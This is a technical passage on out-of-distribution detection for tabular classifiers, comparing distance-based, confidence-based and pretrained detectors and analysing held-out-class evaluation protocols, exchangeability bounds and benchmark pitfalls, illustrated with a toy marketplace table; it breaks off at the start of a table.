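Suppose the toy table gains 50 columns of standard normal noise unrelated to the class. Squared distances add up across columns, so the average squared distance between an ID row and its centre rises from 2 to 52, and the 95% radius rises from 2.45 to 8.36. A row with row A's values in the original columns and the same kind of noise in the others has an average squared distance of 18 + 50 = 68, or a distance of about 8.25. Row A was 73% beyond the old radius, but with the added columns it is typically just inside the new one.

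| Row | Distance with 2 columns (limit 2.45) | Typical distance with 52 columns (limit 8.36) | Chance of a flag | Chance of a flag after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.24 | 8.25 | 40% | 7% |
| C | 6 | 9.27 | 96% | 9% |
| B | 54 | 54.5 | 100% | 100% |

The last column of the table shows the effect of standardising first. The overall standard deviation is 1 for the noise columns and 3 for the two original columns, because there it includes the gaps between the classes. Standardising therefore shrinks the useful differences to a third and leaves the noise unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by using the spread within classes, which keeps row A's chance at 40%.

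A better density model wouldn't help. The exact density flags row A only about 32% of the time, slightly less than the distance to the nearest centre, because all three clouds contribute density there. An isolation forest with 256 rows per tree usually has a depth limit of eight cuts, and about 73% of eight-cut paths never use either of the two informative columns, so most trees can't detect what is unusual about row B, even at 60.

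The exact classifier ignores the noise columns, so its maximum probability still detects row A. This suggests measuring distance after a network has learned which columns matter.

### One sphere per class

Measuring the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary classifier's features assumes that each class's features are normally distributed with the same covariance, although training doesn't enforce this. Deep-MCDD, a method by Lee and colleagues, builds a similar assumption into the training.

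Their network maps a row x to a point f(x) in a learned space with d dimensions. Each class k has a sphere-shaped Gaussian there, with a centre μ_k and one standard deviation σ_k for all directions. The distance from class k is the negative log density, up to a constant:

D_k(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_k‖² / (2σ_k²) + d log σ_k.

The second term penalizes wide classes. Without it, a large enough σ_k would make every row look close to class k. For example, take a point in two dimensions that is 3 units from the centres of two classes. If σ is 1 for one class and 2 for the other, the distances with this term included are 4.5 and about 2.5, so the point fits the wider class better.

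Training adjusts the network, centres and standard deviations together to minimize the average of

D_y(x) − (1/ν) log p(y|x),

where y is the correct class and p(y|x) is the probability the network gives it, computed from the distances and a bias for each class. The first part pulls the rows of a class into a compact ball. The second part pushes the balls apart, and ν sets the balance between the two. The detection score is the smallest D_k(x), so a row looks unfamiliar if it lands outside every ball. Tuning ν needs no OOD data, and Lee and colleagues left it at 1 for all their tables.

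Deep-MCDD standardises the columns first, but its network can learn to undo the damage this does in the toy table. The 50 noise columns only make the balls larger, so suppressing them should lower the training loss. Deep-MCDD beat both the maximum probability and the Mahalanobis distance in most of its held-out-class tests. But the objection by Li and colleagues still applies, because the network may also suppress a column that is useful only for detecting an unknown class.

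### Detectors that learn from synthetic tables

All these methods require a choice of score and settings for each new table, and there are no unknown rows to guide the choice. Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024), in *FoMo-0D*, pretrain one network to do the detection for any table. It works like TabPFN, except that the context contains only ID rows and the prediction is whether a new row is an outlier:

1. A generator creates a table with up to 100 columns and up to five normal clusters. It keeps only rows from the densest 90% of this distribution as ID rows.
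2. It picks some columns at random and multiplies the clusters' variance in them by five. Rows drawn from these inflated clusters become outliers if they fall outside the 90% region.
3. The network receives between 500 and 5,000 ID rows as context and predicts the labels of other rows, half of them outliers. Its weights change to reduce the errors.
4. After 200,000 batches of eight tables each, training ends. For a real table, the user supplies the ID rows as context, and the network scores each new row in about 8 milliseconds without further fitting.

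The inflated clusters stand in for the unknown class. If we inflate both columns of the toy table, about 17% of the generated rows are at least as far from their centre as row A, about 3% are at least as far as row C, and practically none are as far as row B. Shen and colleagues also apply a quantile transform in their main experiments, which removes most of the difference between 12 and 60.

On 57 real tables, FoMo-0D did better than most of 26 other detectors. It was significantly worse than the best, a diffusion-based method called DTE-NP, but not significantly different from the second best, the k-nearest-neighbour distance.

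*From Zero to Hero* extends the approach with a larger network, OutFormer. Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, use five kinds of synthetic outlier:

- *Inflated clusters*, as in FoMo-0D.
- *Measurement outliers.* The generator builds tables in which some columns cause others, then adds a large error to one column and lets it affect the columns that depend on it.
- *Structural outliers.* It removes or reverses some of these causal links.
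- *Probabilistic outliers.* It pushes some columns to very high or low values for their distribution.
- *Dependence outliers.* It scrambles the relation between columns, so each value can be ordinary while the combination is not.

Row B resembles a probabilistic outlier and row A a dependence outlier. Ding and colleagues trained separate networks on each kind of outlier to see whether one kind can replace another. A network trained on dependence outliers had an AUROC of 0.99 on new tables with such outliers, but only 0.75 to 0.81 on the other four kinds. Part of this drop comes from differences in the ID data. But a network trained on probabilistic outliers reached only 0.86 on dependence outliers, even though the same generator produces the ID rows for both. Measurement and structural outliers, by contrast, were almost interchangeable. A proxy can therefore work well for one unknown distribution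 and poorly for another even when the ID data are of the same kind.

Training on a random mix of all five kinds gave an average AUROC of 0.898 on ADBench, lower than the 0.920 from training on inflated clusters alone. A training schedule that favoured tables with a useful level of difficulty raised the average to 0.926. The final OutFormer also averages its scores over 50 random selections of context rows and columns.

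Ding and colleagues compared it with 11 other detectors on ADBench and on two new collections, about 1,500 tables in total. These are some of the average ranks by AUROC, where 1 would mean first place on every table:

| Detector | 57 ADBench tables | All tables |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.02 | 5.06 |
| TabPFN, predicting each column from the others | 4.74 | 5.39 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 5.05 | 5.41 |
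| DTE-NP | 5.12 | 5.04 |
| FoMo-0D | 6.00 | 6.45 |
| Local outlier factor | 6.04 | 6.17 |
| Isolation forest | 8.46 | 6.57 |

OutFormer ranks first on ADBench. Ding and colleagues describe its lead over every baseline there as significant, but their p-values for AUROC are 0.12 against TabPFN and 0.06 against both DTE-NP and the neighbour distance. Across all tables, OutFormer is level with DTE-NP, and it beats the neighbour distance on 45% of tables and ties on 14%. It does better by AUPR, for which Ding and colleagues report a significant lead over every baseline. Its practical advantage is that users don't have to choose settings for a new table. OutFormer has 45 million parameters and was trained on 1.5 million synthetic tables, but its AUROC is only modestly better than that of the distance to a few neighbours.

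### Testing many rows at once

A single row like A may be ambiguous in 52 columns, but a hundred such rows are not, because the noise averages out. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, August 2026) proposed a test for whole batches of rows. A probabilistic circuit is a density model that combines simple distributions of single columns by multiplying them and taking weighted averages. Each intermediate step gives the probability of some of a row's values.

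The test collects these probabilities in a vector L(x) for each row and averages the vectors over a batch of T rows. It then measures the distance between this average and the average that the circuit implies. Random variation in a batch average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so larger batches allow a lower threshold and make smaller shifts detectable. The method covers only columns with discrete values, so a user would first have to group prices, for example, into ranges.

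Bhumika K and colleagues tested it on five tables, training on one class and treating each of the other classes in turn as OOD. The results below are averages at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The comparison method uses only the probability of the whole row.

| Rows per batch | Detection, all steps | False alarms, all steps | Detection, whole row only | False alarms, whole row only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
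| 1 | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 7% | 28% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 54% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 18% | 77% | 45% |

False alarms rise with batch size because the circuit only approximates the ID data. Suppose a column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the model, but its true mean is 0.1. A standard test of the average at the 5% level gives a false alarm for 5.1% of single rows, 17% of batches of 100 and 89% of batches of 1,000. The data do differ from the model, but the operator wanted to detect new classes. When Bhumika K and colleagues drew batches from the circuit itself, their test's false-alarm rate stayed between 6% and 7% at every batch size. On handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 gave 18% false alarms at a resolution of 7 × 7 pixels and 82% at the full 28 × 28, where the circuit fits less well.

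Setting the threshold with batches of real ID rows would bring false alarms back to the nominal rate, but shifts no larger than the model's own error would go undetected. Bhumika K and colleagues avoid using real rows because they assume only the trained circuit is available in deployment.

The detection rates also apply only to OOD batches in which every row comes from the unknown class. If bicycles make up 5% of new listings, they move the batch average only a twentieth as far as they would in an all-bicycle batch. Detecting them with the same reliability takes roughly 400 times as many rows, or 4,000 instead of 10, and false alarms increase with batch size. An alarm also doesn't identify which listings are bicycles.

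### New lamps and new classes

Li and colleagues argue that distance scores also make errors, because an input can be far from the training data without belonging to an unknown class. Suppose the second class of the toy table is lamps. A new seller's lamp has the values of row C, (12,0), and a bicycle has those of row A, (3,3). Distance ranks the lamp (6) as more suspicious than the bicycle (4.24). Maximum probability accepts the lamp and flags the bicycle, which is what the marketplace wants.

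This problem is almost certain with some columns, such as the date of each listing. Every future row lies outside the training range, so any distance score that uses the raw date will eventually flag everything. Removing the date is an easy choice because we know that a later date is harmless. It is less clear what to do with the price, since an unusual price may mean a new seller or a new kind of product.

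A learned space can help if the training data contain many sellers. Deep-MCDD pulls all lamps into one ball, which encourages the network to ignore differences between known sellers' lamps. It may then accept lamps from similar new sellers, but the training doesn't encourage it to ignore differences that never appear among the known sellers' lamps.

Li and colleagues are right about what distance measures, but how much it matters depends on how much trouble a needless flag causes. The training data has no lamp at (12,0), so the classifier's label there is an extrapolation, and a hospital might want a person to check such a case. A marketplace with thousands of new sellers a day probably can't have a person check every one. Its usual calibration rows come from sellers already in the training data, so they don't show how often the detector would raise false alarms for new sellers. To estimate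 that rate, the marketplace would have to exclude some sellers from training and calibration and count how many of their lamps the detector flags.

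## Holding out a class as a proxy for the unknown

In a table with many irrelevant columns, a confidence score detects an unknown class at row A better than a distance score does, but the distance score is better at row C. To choose between them, an operator needs evidence about what unknown classes look like, but has labels only for the known classes. Holding out one of these gives the operator a class that the model has never seen.

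### The protocol and its variants

Take a marketplace with K product categories, and suppose lamps are the class to hold out. The experiment has six steps:

1. Remove every lamp from the data.
2. Split the rows of the other K − 1 classes into training, calibration and test rows.
3. Train the classifier and the detector on the training rows. The means and standard deviations for standardising the columns must also come from these rows alone.
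4. Choose a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of the calibration rows.
5. Score the test rows and the lamps.
6. Count flagged lamps as detections and flagged test rows as false alarms, or compute the AUROC between the two groups.

The ID rows being scored must not have been used in training. For example, a detector that scores each row by its distance to the nearest training row gives every training row a score of zero. If step 5 scored training rows instead of test rows, this detector would get an AUROC of 1 even for a held-out class whose rows look just like those of a known class.

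There are three common ways to choose which classes to hold out:

| Variant | Known classes | Held-out classes | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-class-out | K − 1 | 1 | K, one per class |
| One class against the rest | 1 | K − 1 | K, one per class |
| Fixed split | Some | The others | 1 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup experiment used a fixed split of 15 known subjects and five unknown ones. Treating one class as known and the rest as unknown is standard in anomaly detection, where the training data usually have no class labels. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, call this setup a litmus test that virtually all deep-learning papers in that field use. But it is a poor model of the marketplace. With one known class there is nothing to classify, so the highest class probability is always 1 and confidence scores are useless. The ID data also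 form a single cluster, so there is no gap between clusters where a row like A could fall.

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, recommend leave-one-class-out as the default test for object recognition. They discourage testing one class against the rest because real one-class applications usually look for subtle variations of one object, such as a faulty part, rather than a collection of very different objects. They object to a fixed split because it may favour a method by accident. In ImageNet, ringneck snakes mostly appear in people's hands and race cars on race tracks. If the ringneck snake is held out, a detector that responds to hands will seem to work well. Repeating the experiment with each class held out in turn reduces the effect of such luck.

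### Why another data set is a weaker test

Image researchers more often train on one data set and treat a different one as OOD. Ahmed and Courville object that an object classifier should flag a new kind of object, but not a familiar object photographed with a new camera or against an unusual background. Two data sets usually differ in objects, cameras and backgrounds, so a detector can separate them without using any information about the objects. Images labelled OOD can also belong to the training classes. Tiny ImageNet, a common OOD set for CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes.

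To show how easy these tests are, Ahmed and Courville fitted a very simple density model to CIFAR-10. It is a mixture of three normal distributions for the values of individual pixels in each colour channel, so it ignores shapes entirely. They measured average precision, a form of AUPR:

| Images treated as OOD | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
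| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2% |
| A held-out CIFAR-10 class, average of ten | 11.2% |

The cropped scenes are mostly patches of uniform colour, and a measure of how many edges an image contains reached about 87.5% on them. The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because the chance levels differ. If each test used all the available test images, chance is about 50% for the other data sets and 10% for a held-out class. Even allowing for this, the pixel model is almost perfect on four of the five data sets and hardly better than guessing on held-out classes.

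The highest class probability did better on the held-out classes, with an average precision of 35% overall, but results for individual classes ranged from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer. The classifiers' accuracy on the remaining classes did not indicate this spread, since it only varied from 95.6% to 97.1%. Finer distinctions were harder. Among six kinds of spider, the average precision for one held-out species was only 13%, below the 16.7% expected by chance.

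The argument for holding out a class is even stronger for tabular data. Another table usually has different columns, so the detector can't take its rows as input. A held-out class has the same columns and units as the known classes, and mostly the same sellers. Because of that similarity, the test covers only new classes, and other shifts need separate tests.

### Testing a detector and choosing its settings

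The simplest use of a held-out class is to test a finished detector. The rows of the class do not influence the detector and are used only to compute its detection rate or AUROC.

An operator can also use held-out rows to choose settings, such as the number of neighbours in a distance score, or to set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of those rows. Because the detector is then tuned on the held-out class, testing it on that class overstates its performance, and a fair test needs other classes.

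Mondal and colleagues developed a tuning procedure of this kind for image classifiers. They found that the ranking of detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark can change with the data set that supplies the tuning images. Their procedure avoids outside data:

1. Pick M classes at random, hold them out and train a network on the others. Do this several times with different random choices.
2. For each network, draw several samples of ID images and held-out images.
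3. Search for the detector settings with the best average result over all the networks and samples.
4. Use those settings with the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

A small M gives the detector few examples of what an unknown class can look like, but a large M makes the new networks differ too much from the one the operator will deploy. Mondal and colleagues choose M by repeating the measurement on fresh images from the same held-out classes. This checks whether the settings work on new images, but not whether they work on new classes.

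Mondal and colleagues report that the procedure beats tuning on artificial images for detectors with many settings, and does about as well for detectors with few. They argue that held-out classes lie close to the ID data, so a detector tuned on these hard cases should also handle more distant ones. The toy table gives a counterexample for confidence scores, which detect most of an unknown class at A but miss one at C, even though C is further from the known classes.

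### Training a detector on held-out classes

The most ambitious use is to train on the held-out rows as examples of the unknown. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, did this with STL-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles:

1. Set two classes aside for the final test, and train the main classifier on the other eight.
2. Choose two of those eight as simulated unknowns, and train another classifier on the remaining six.
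3. Run this classifier on images from all eight classes. Record its logits for each image and for five altered versions of it: mirrored, blurred, grey, with more contrast and with different brightness.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all 28 possible pairs of simulated unknowns.
5. Train a small network to recognise the simulated unknowns from the recorded logits.
6. Attach this network to the main classifier, and test it on images from all ten classes.

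The small network learns from classifiers with six outputs but must work with one that has eight. Bahat and Shakhnarovich therefore rank the classes by their logits for the original image and keep only the top five, so the network's input always has the same length and contains no class names. The altered images are useful because the logits of a correctly classified image tend to change less under harmless alterations.

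They repeated the whole experiment with ten different pairs of test classes. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.715 |
| Trained network, original image only | 0.716 |
| Trained network, original and altered images | 0.762 |

Training on held-out classes added almost nothing when the network received only the original image's logits; the improvement came from adding the altered images. The results also only partly measure detection of new classes, because Bahat and Shakhnarovich counted misclassified images of known classes as unknown too. The main classifier was only 57% accurate on average, so if every class had equally many test images, about 63% of the images counted as unknown were errors on known classes.

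This method leaves the main classifier unchanged. Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, train the classifiers themselves on held-out classes. They divide the classes into five equal groups and train five classifiers, each with a different group left out. For CIFAR-100, every classifier has 80 known classes and 20 left-out ones. It minimizes the usual classification loss plus a multiple of

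max(m + average entropy of known images − average entropy of left-out images, 0).

Here m is a margin, which Vyas and colleagues set to 0.4. If the average entropy is 0.1 for known images and 0.3 for left-out images, the extra term is 0.2. It reaches zero once the average for left-out images rises to 0.5, and stays at zero if that average rises further. They chose a margin because their experiments suggested that maximizing the entropy of left-out images leads to overfitting.

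In deployment, every image goes through all five classifiers, and the detector averages their confidence. Each known class was held out from only one classifier, so the other four should be confident about its images. None of the five was trained to recognize an unknown class, so their average confidence should be lower on its images. The ensemble can still classify images, with an error rate of 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 19.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.5% and 22.3% for the ordinary version of the same network.

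Vyas and colleagues report better detection than ODIN on several benchmarks. However, their method still relied on another data set, a collection of scenes called iSUN, to choose settings and decide which version of each classifier to keep. Their test sets were other collections of scenes and objects, along with random noise. The results therefore don't establish how well the ensemble detects an unknown class from the same data set as the training classes.

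Any method that trains on examples of the unknown can learn those examples instead of a general idea of the unknown, as happened with Li and colleagues' cups and skyscrapers. Using many different held-out classes, as both leave-out methods do, should reduce this problem, but those classes can't include kinds that the data set lacks.

### Other proxies

Held-out classes compete with several other substitutes for the unknown distribution. In the toy table, each leads to a detector for different rows:

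| Proxy | What it requires | Unknown rows it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out class | Several labelled classes | Those near wherever the held-out class lies |
| Misclassified ID rows | A classifier that makes enough mistakes | Row A, close to the class boundaries |
| Another data set | The same columns | Depends on the data set |
| Uniform synthetic rows | A finite box | Mostly distant rows such as B, if the box is large |
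| Rows that an existing detector flags | A detector | Those the detector already catches |

DeVries and Taylor tested misclassified images as a proxy for OOD images when choosing a threshold for their learned confidence score. They measured detection error, the average of the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images missed. For three CIFAR-10 networks, thresholds chosen with real OOD images gave errors of 10.9%, 9.7% and 9.1%, compared with 12.7%, 10.6% and 10.8% for thresholds chosen with misclassified images. The thresholds chosen with misclassified images were stricter in every test, so they flagged more ID and OOD images. This is a small increase in error, but the OOD images all came from other data sets, not from held-out classes.

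Liznerski and colleagues trained a network to separate one ImageNet class from random photographs of other things, taken from another data set. With only 256 of these photographs, the network beat the best earlier methods. The same approach failed on manufacturing defects, where it reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with about 0.99 for the best specialised method. Adding more random photographs had little effect, since pictures of cats and trucks provide little information about what a defective screw looks like.

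They also searched for the best and worst single photograph to use as the only training outlier. For ten ImageNet classes, the average AUROC was 0.76 with the best choices and 0.26 with the worst. These are deliberate extremes, but a bad proxy can make a detector worse than guessing.

Mondal and colleagues tried two kinds of synthetic outliers, Gaussian noise and images with small adversarial changes, which are calculated to increase the classifier's loss. Neither was consistently the best substitute across data sets and networks. Both also require the operator to choose a setting, either the noise level or the size of the change. The results with noise varied considerably with the level, and the operator still lacks data for choosing it.

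In *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) used existing detectors to select OOD rows from ten ordinary tables. On each table they ran either OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output to a classifier, or temperature scaling, which adjusts the classifier's confidence. They then picked a threshold by hand in the tail of the score distribution and labelled the rows beyond it OOD. To confirm the labels, they checked that a simple model did worse on those rows. On Adult, a table for predicting whether a person has a high income, accuracy was 78% on an ordinary test set and 27% on the selected rows.

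This confirmation is circular. A detector that uses low confidence selects rows that are hard to classify, so the classifier should be less accurate on them even if every row comes from the training distribution. In the toy table, a confidence threshold would select ordinary rows near the boundaries between the three clouds. It would never select row B, even if B were in the table. New detectors also score higher on a benchmark built from such labels when they agree with the old detector, including where the old one is wrong.

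Ginanjar and colleagues wanted to compare how well models predict the labels of difficult rows. The selected rows may be a reasonable stress test for that, but they can't serve as ground truth for detection the way a held-out class can, because a held-out class gets its label from the data's annotators and not from a detector.

### The assumption behind the inference

A detection rate on held-out lamps measures only how well the detector finds lamps. To generalize from lamps to a class that first appears next year, we need an assumption that connects the two, and the natural one is that classes are exchangeable.

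Fix a set of known classes and train the detector on them once. Test it on m held-out classes, which gives m detection rates, and suppose one new class arrives later. The assumption is that the m + 1 classes are exchangeable. The consequence follows in four steps:

1. The detector is the same for all m + 1 classes and has learned from none of them, so their detection rates are exchangeable too.
2. Each class therefore has the same chance of having a lower detection rate than all the others.
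3. At most one class can be lower than all the others, so these m + 1 equal chances add up to at most 1.
4. The chance that the new class is detected worse than all m held-out classes is therefore at most 1/(m + 1).

The bound is 50% with one held-out class, 20% with four, 10% with nine and 5% with 19. It took 19 calibration rows for the conformal p-value to reach 5% for the same reason. The argument also applies to AUROC or any other performance measure.

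The bound limits how often the new class will have the lowest detection rate, but not how low that rate can be. If the lowest rate among the 19 held-out classes is 70%, the new class could still have a rate of zero. The bound also applies to only one new class. If there are five, the chance that at least one is detected worse than all 19 held-out classes can be as high as 5/24, or 21%.

Like the conformal guarantee, the bound is an average over possible choices of held-out classes. An operator may want to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of future classes will be harder than the hardest held-out one. If classes are independent draws from one source, this fails only when none of the m held-out classes is among the hardest 5%, which has probability 0.95^m. Keeping that probability below 5% takes at least 59 held-out classes.

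### Why more rows do not help

The m in the bound is the number of classes. A million examples of lamps give a very precise detection rate for lamps, but together they add only one to m.

Suppose true detection rates vary between classes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 100 rows per class, random sampling adds a standard error of at most about 5 points to each measured rate, so the average over the held-out classes depends more on which classes are held out than on which rows are sampled.

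| Held-out classes | Rows per class | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | up to 9.2 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 8.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | up to 4.6 points |

Multiplying the number of rows by 100 barely changes the error, while multiplying the number of classes by four halves it. A confidence interval that treats all 50,000 rows in the middle case as independent evidence about unknown classes would be far too narrow.

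The classes also have to vary in the way future classes will. Nineteen kinds of shoe don't satisfy the assumption if the next new product is a bicycle. Choosing the held-out classes at random doesn't ensure this, because it only makes them exchangeable with the other known classes. A marketplace probably created its first categories for its most popular products, and later categories may differ from them systematically.

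### The assumption on the toy table

For the toy table, suppose there is a fourth labelled class to hold out, and the detectors train on the original three. The table also has the 50 noise columns from before, which affect the distance score but not the exact classifier. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rates are approximately:

| Centre of the held-out class | Highest class probability | Distance to nearest centre |
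|---|---|---|
| A, (3,3) | 84% | 22% |
| C, (12,0) | 0% | 88% |

Someone whose fourth class lies at A would choose the confidence score, while someone whose fourth class lies at C would reject it as worthless, and each would be right about the class they tested.

This reversal can happen even when the classes are exchangeable. If every class outside the original three is equally likely to lie at A or C, independently of the others, then the held-out class lies at A and the new class at C 25% of the time. In those cases the confidence score does worse on the new class than on the held-out one, and the bound for m = 1 allows this up to 50% of the time. With several held-out classes, some would probably lie at C, and the operator would notice the problem. If the labelled classes all come from places like A and future classes come from places like C, the classes are not exchangeable, and adding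 more labelled classes would only make the operator more confident in the wrong score.

### Why leave-one-class-out is only approximate

The derivation requires a single detector that was not trained on any of the m held-out classes. A fixed split provides one, but with 19 held-out categories, the tested classifier can't recognise any of those 19. If the operator then retrains it on all the categories, the deployed detector differs from the one that was tested.

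Leave-one-class-out uses every class for both training and testing, so each result comes from a different detector. Suppose there are K known classes and one new class. The deployed detector is trained on the K known classes and then encounters the new one. An exact comparison would use K other detectors, each trained on the new class and all but one of the known classes, but nobody can train those before the new class arrives. Leave-one-class-out instead trains each detector on K − 1 known classes, one fewer than the deployed detector, so step 1 of the derivation no longer holds.

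Removing a class can change what the classifier learns. This happens when we apply leave-one-class-out to the three original classes of the toy table, again with the noise columns:

| Held-out class | Highest class probability | Distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|---|
| First, (0,0) | 99% | 79% |
| Second, (6,0) | 5% | 88% |
| Third, (0,6) | 5% | 88% |
| Average | 36% | 85% |

When the second class is held out, only the second column separates the two remaining classes, so the exact classifier ignores the first column. The held-out rows differ from the first class only in that ignored column, so they get the same confidence as ID rows, and the detector's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The deployed classifier, however, is trained on all three classes and uses both columns.

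The averages favour distance by a wide margin, although the deployed confidence score would do much better than distance on an unknown class at A. This discrepancy arises partly because there are only three classes, so each one determines much of what the classifier learns. With 100 classes, removing one usually changes the classifier much less, so the leave-one-class-out results should be closer to those of the deployed detector.

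## Building and reading a benchmark made of held-out classes

In the toy table, the same confidence score detects 99% of one held-out class and 5% of another. A benchmark's result therefore depends on decisions its designers make before running any detector, most obviously which class to hold out.

### Choosing the class

Holding out every class in turn avoids having to choose one, but it counts all classes equally, even those that look nothing like the unknowns an operator expects. For their main results, Wu and colleagues hold out the smallest class in each table that has at least 30 rows. This removes little of the classifier's training data, and a class that has only just appeared would usually be small too. But it leaves few OOD rows for the test, and they accept trials with as few as ten. If the true AUROC is 0.8, the sampling error of a single trial has a standard deviation, by a common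 approximation, of about 0.08 with ten OOD rows and about 0.03 with 100.

The labels also have to mark different kinds of things. Suppose a table lists wines graded from 1 to 4 and a researcher holds out grade 2. The held-out wines probably overlap with those of grades 1 and 3, so a poor result may reflect the grading scale more than the detector.

Zhang and colleagues also object that splitting one data set by class leaves fewer classes on both sides, though they accept that it suits near-OOD detection because the two parts differ in little except their classes. A common split of CIFAR-10 has six known classes and four unknown ones, which is much simpler than most real applications. Their alternative is to use a second data set from the same source, such as CIFAR-100, which comes from the same large image collection as CIFAR-10. For tabular data, a second data set from the same source with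 identical columns is rarely available.

### Preprocessing without the held-out class

Lee and colleagues describe standardising their tables before removing the OOD class, so the unknown class can affect the means and standard deviations.

This mistake can make a detector look better or worse than it is. To see it look worse, take the toy table with its 50 noise columns and add a held-out class of the same size as the others, centred on row B at (60,0). If we standardise using only the three known classes, the first column has a standard deviation of 3, and a detector that uses the distance to the nearest centre catches practically every held-out row. If we include the held-out class, that standard deviation rises to about 25. The held-out class is then 2.1 units from the nearest known centre instead of 18, and the same detector catches only about 10% of its rows.

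With a quantile transform, the same mistake makes the test too easy. If we fit the transform on all four classes, the held-out rows take values from 0.75 to 1 in the first column and the known rows take the values below that, so a detector that flags anything above the largest ID value catches every held-out row. If we fit it on the known classes alone, every held-out row gets the value 1, the same as the largest training value, and the detector catches none.

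The same applies to any step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing values or selecting columns. In deployment, none of these steps will have learned from examples of the unknown class.

### Separate classes for tuning and testing

Tuning and testing a detector on the same held-out class overstates its performance, even when tuning doesn't improve the detector. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and measurement adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 measured AUROCs will be about 0.89 on average. The chosen setting may also suit that class better than others.

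Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a scheme called OD-test to prevent this. It uses three image data sets:

1. Train the underlying model on the source data set, which counts as ID.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate fresh source images from a validation data set, which plays the part of the unknown.
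3. Measure accuracy at separating other source images from a target data set that the detector has never encountered. The validation and target sets should have no classes in common.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of data sets, and average the results.

Both sides count equally in the accuracy, so guessing gets 50%. Shafaei and colleagues compared 308 such triplets with 46 ordinary tests that used the same outlier data set for tuning and testing. The more freedom a method had to adapt to the validation outliers, the more the ordinary tests overstated its accuracy. The clearest example is a network trained directly to tell source images from validation outliers, which was nearly perfect on those two data sets but averaged only 68% accuracy with a third. Even ODIN, the best method on realistic high-dimensional images, averaged below 80%.

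OD-test also measures whether a threshold chosen with one kind of outlier works for another, because Shafaei and colleagues require every method to fix its threshold before it is run on the target data. AUROC does not measure this, since a score can rank rows well even when the threshold is wrong.

The same scheme works within a table if one held-out class, the validation class, is used to choose the detector's settings and another is used to test it. A table with six classes gives 30 ordered pairs but needs only 15 classifiers, because swapping the roles of the two held-out classes doesn't change the training data. Each classifier learns only four of the six classes, so it resembles the deployed classifier less closely than a leave-one-class-out classifier does. A detector with no settings to choose doesn't need the validation class.

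OpenOOD v1.5 also separates validation data from test data. Earlier studies had tuned detectors on test images, including the OOD ones, so Zhang and colleagues set aside validation images of both kinds. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, the latter from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't occur in the test. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Methods that train on outliers get another 597 classes, none of which occur in the test. The first version of OpenOOD didn't keep training outliers separate from the test classes, and Zhang and colleagues say this overlap had turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

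Training outliers can resemble the test outliers even when the two sets share no classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID, outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the methods, at 0.883. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. On the far-OOD sets, outlier exposure scored 0.814, slightly below the 0.824 of the nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't train on outliers.

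A benchmark with several ID data sets also shows how far a ranking of methods generalizes. No method came first in every case. On near-OOD data, the neighbour distance beat the highest class probability for CIFAR-10 (0.906 against 0.880) but lost to it for ImageNet-1K (0.711 against 0.760).

### Classes that a pretrained model has already seen

A tabular foundation model can learn about a held-out class before the experiment begins. If its pretraining data included the table, the network's weights still hold information about the class after it is removed from the context rows, so the class is not unknown to the model.

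Some of these models, such as TabDPT, learn from real public tables. Wu and colleagues therefore excluded tables that appear in the pretraining collections of TabDPT or Real-TabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN, but only when choosing tables from outside BeyondArena. That existing collection of 142 tasks supplied nine of their 16 candidate tables, and those nine could still be in the pretraining data. This risk mainly affects the experiments they repeated with TabDPT, because most of their results use TabPFN v2, which learned from synthetic tables.

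Well-known public tables can still influence a model pretrained only on synthetic data, because developers may compare versions of the model on those tables and keep the one that does best. A benchmark designer can limit this by withholding the test labels or using tables that became public after the model was released.

### How rare the unknown rows are

The mix of ID and OOD rows in a test set is usually a by-product of the protocol. Shafaei and colleagues weight the two sides equally. Lee and colleagues test on every row of the held-out class but only a fifth of the ID rows, so with six classes of equal size, half of the test rows are OOD. In contrast, unknown products probably make up far less than half of a marketplace's new listings.

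The detection rate and false-alarm rate don't depend on this mix, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If π is the share of OOD rows, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, that share is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Take a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. For every 10,000 rows:

| OOD share | Unknown rows flagged | Known rows flagged | Correct alarms |
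|---|---|---|---|
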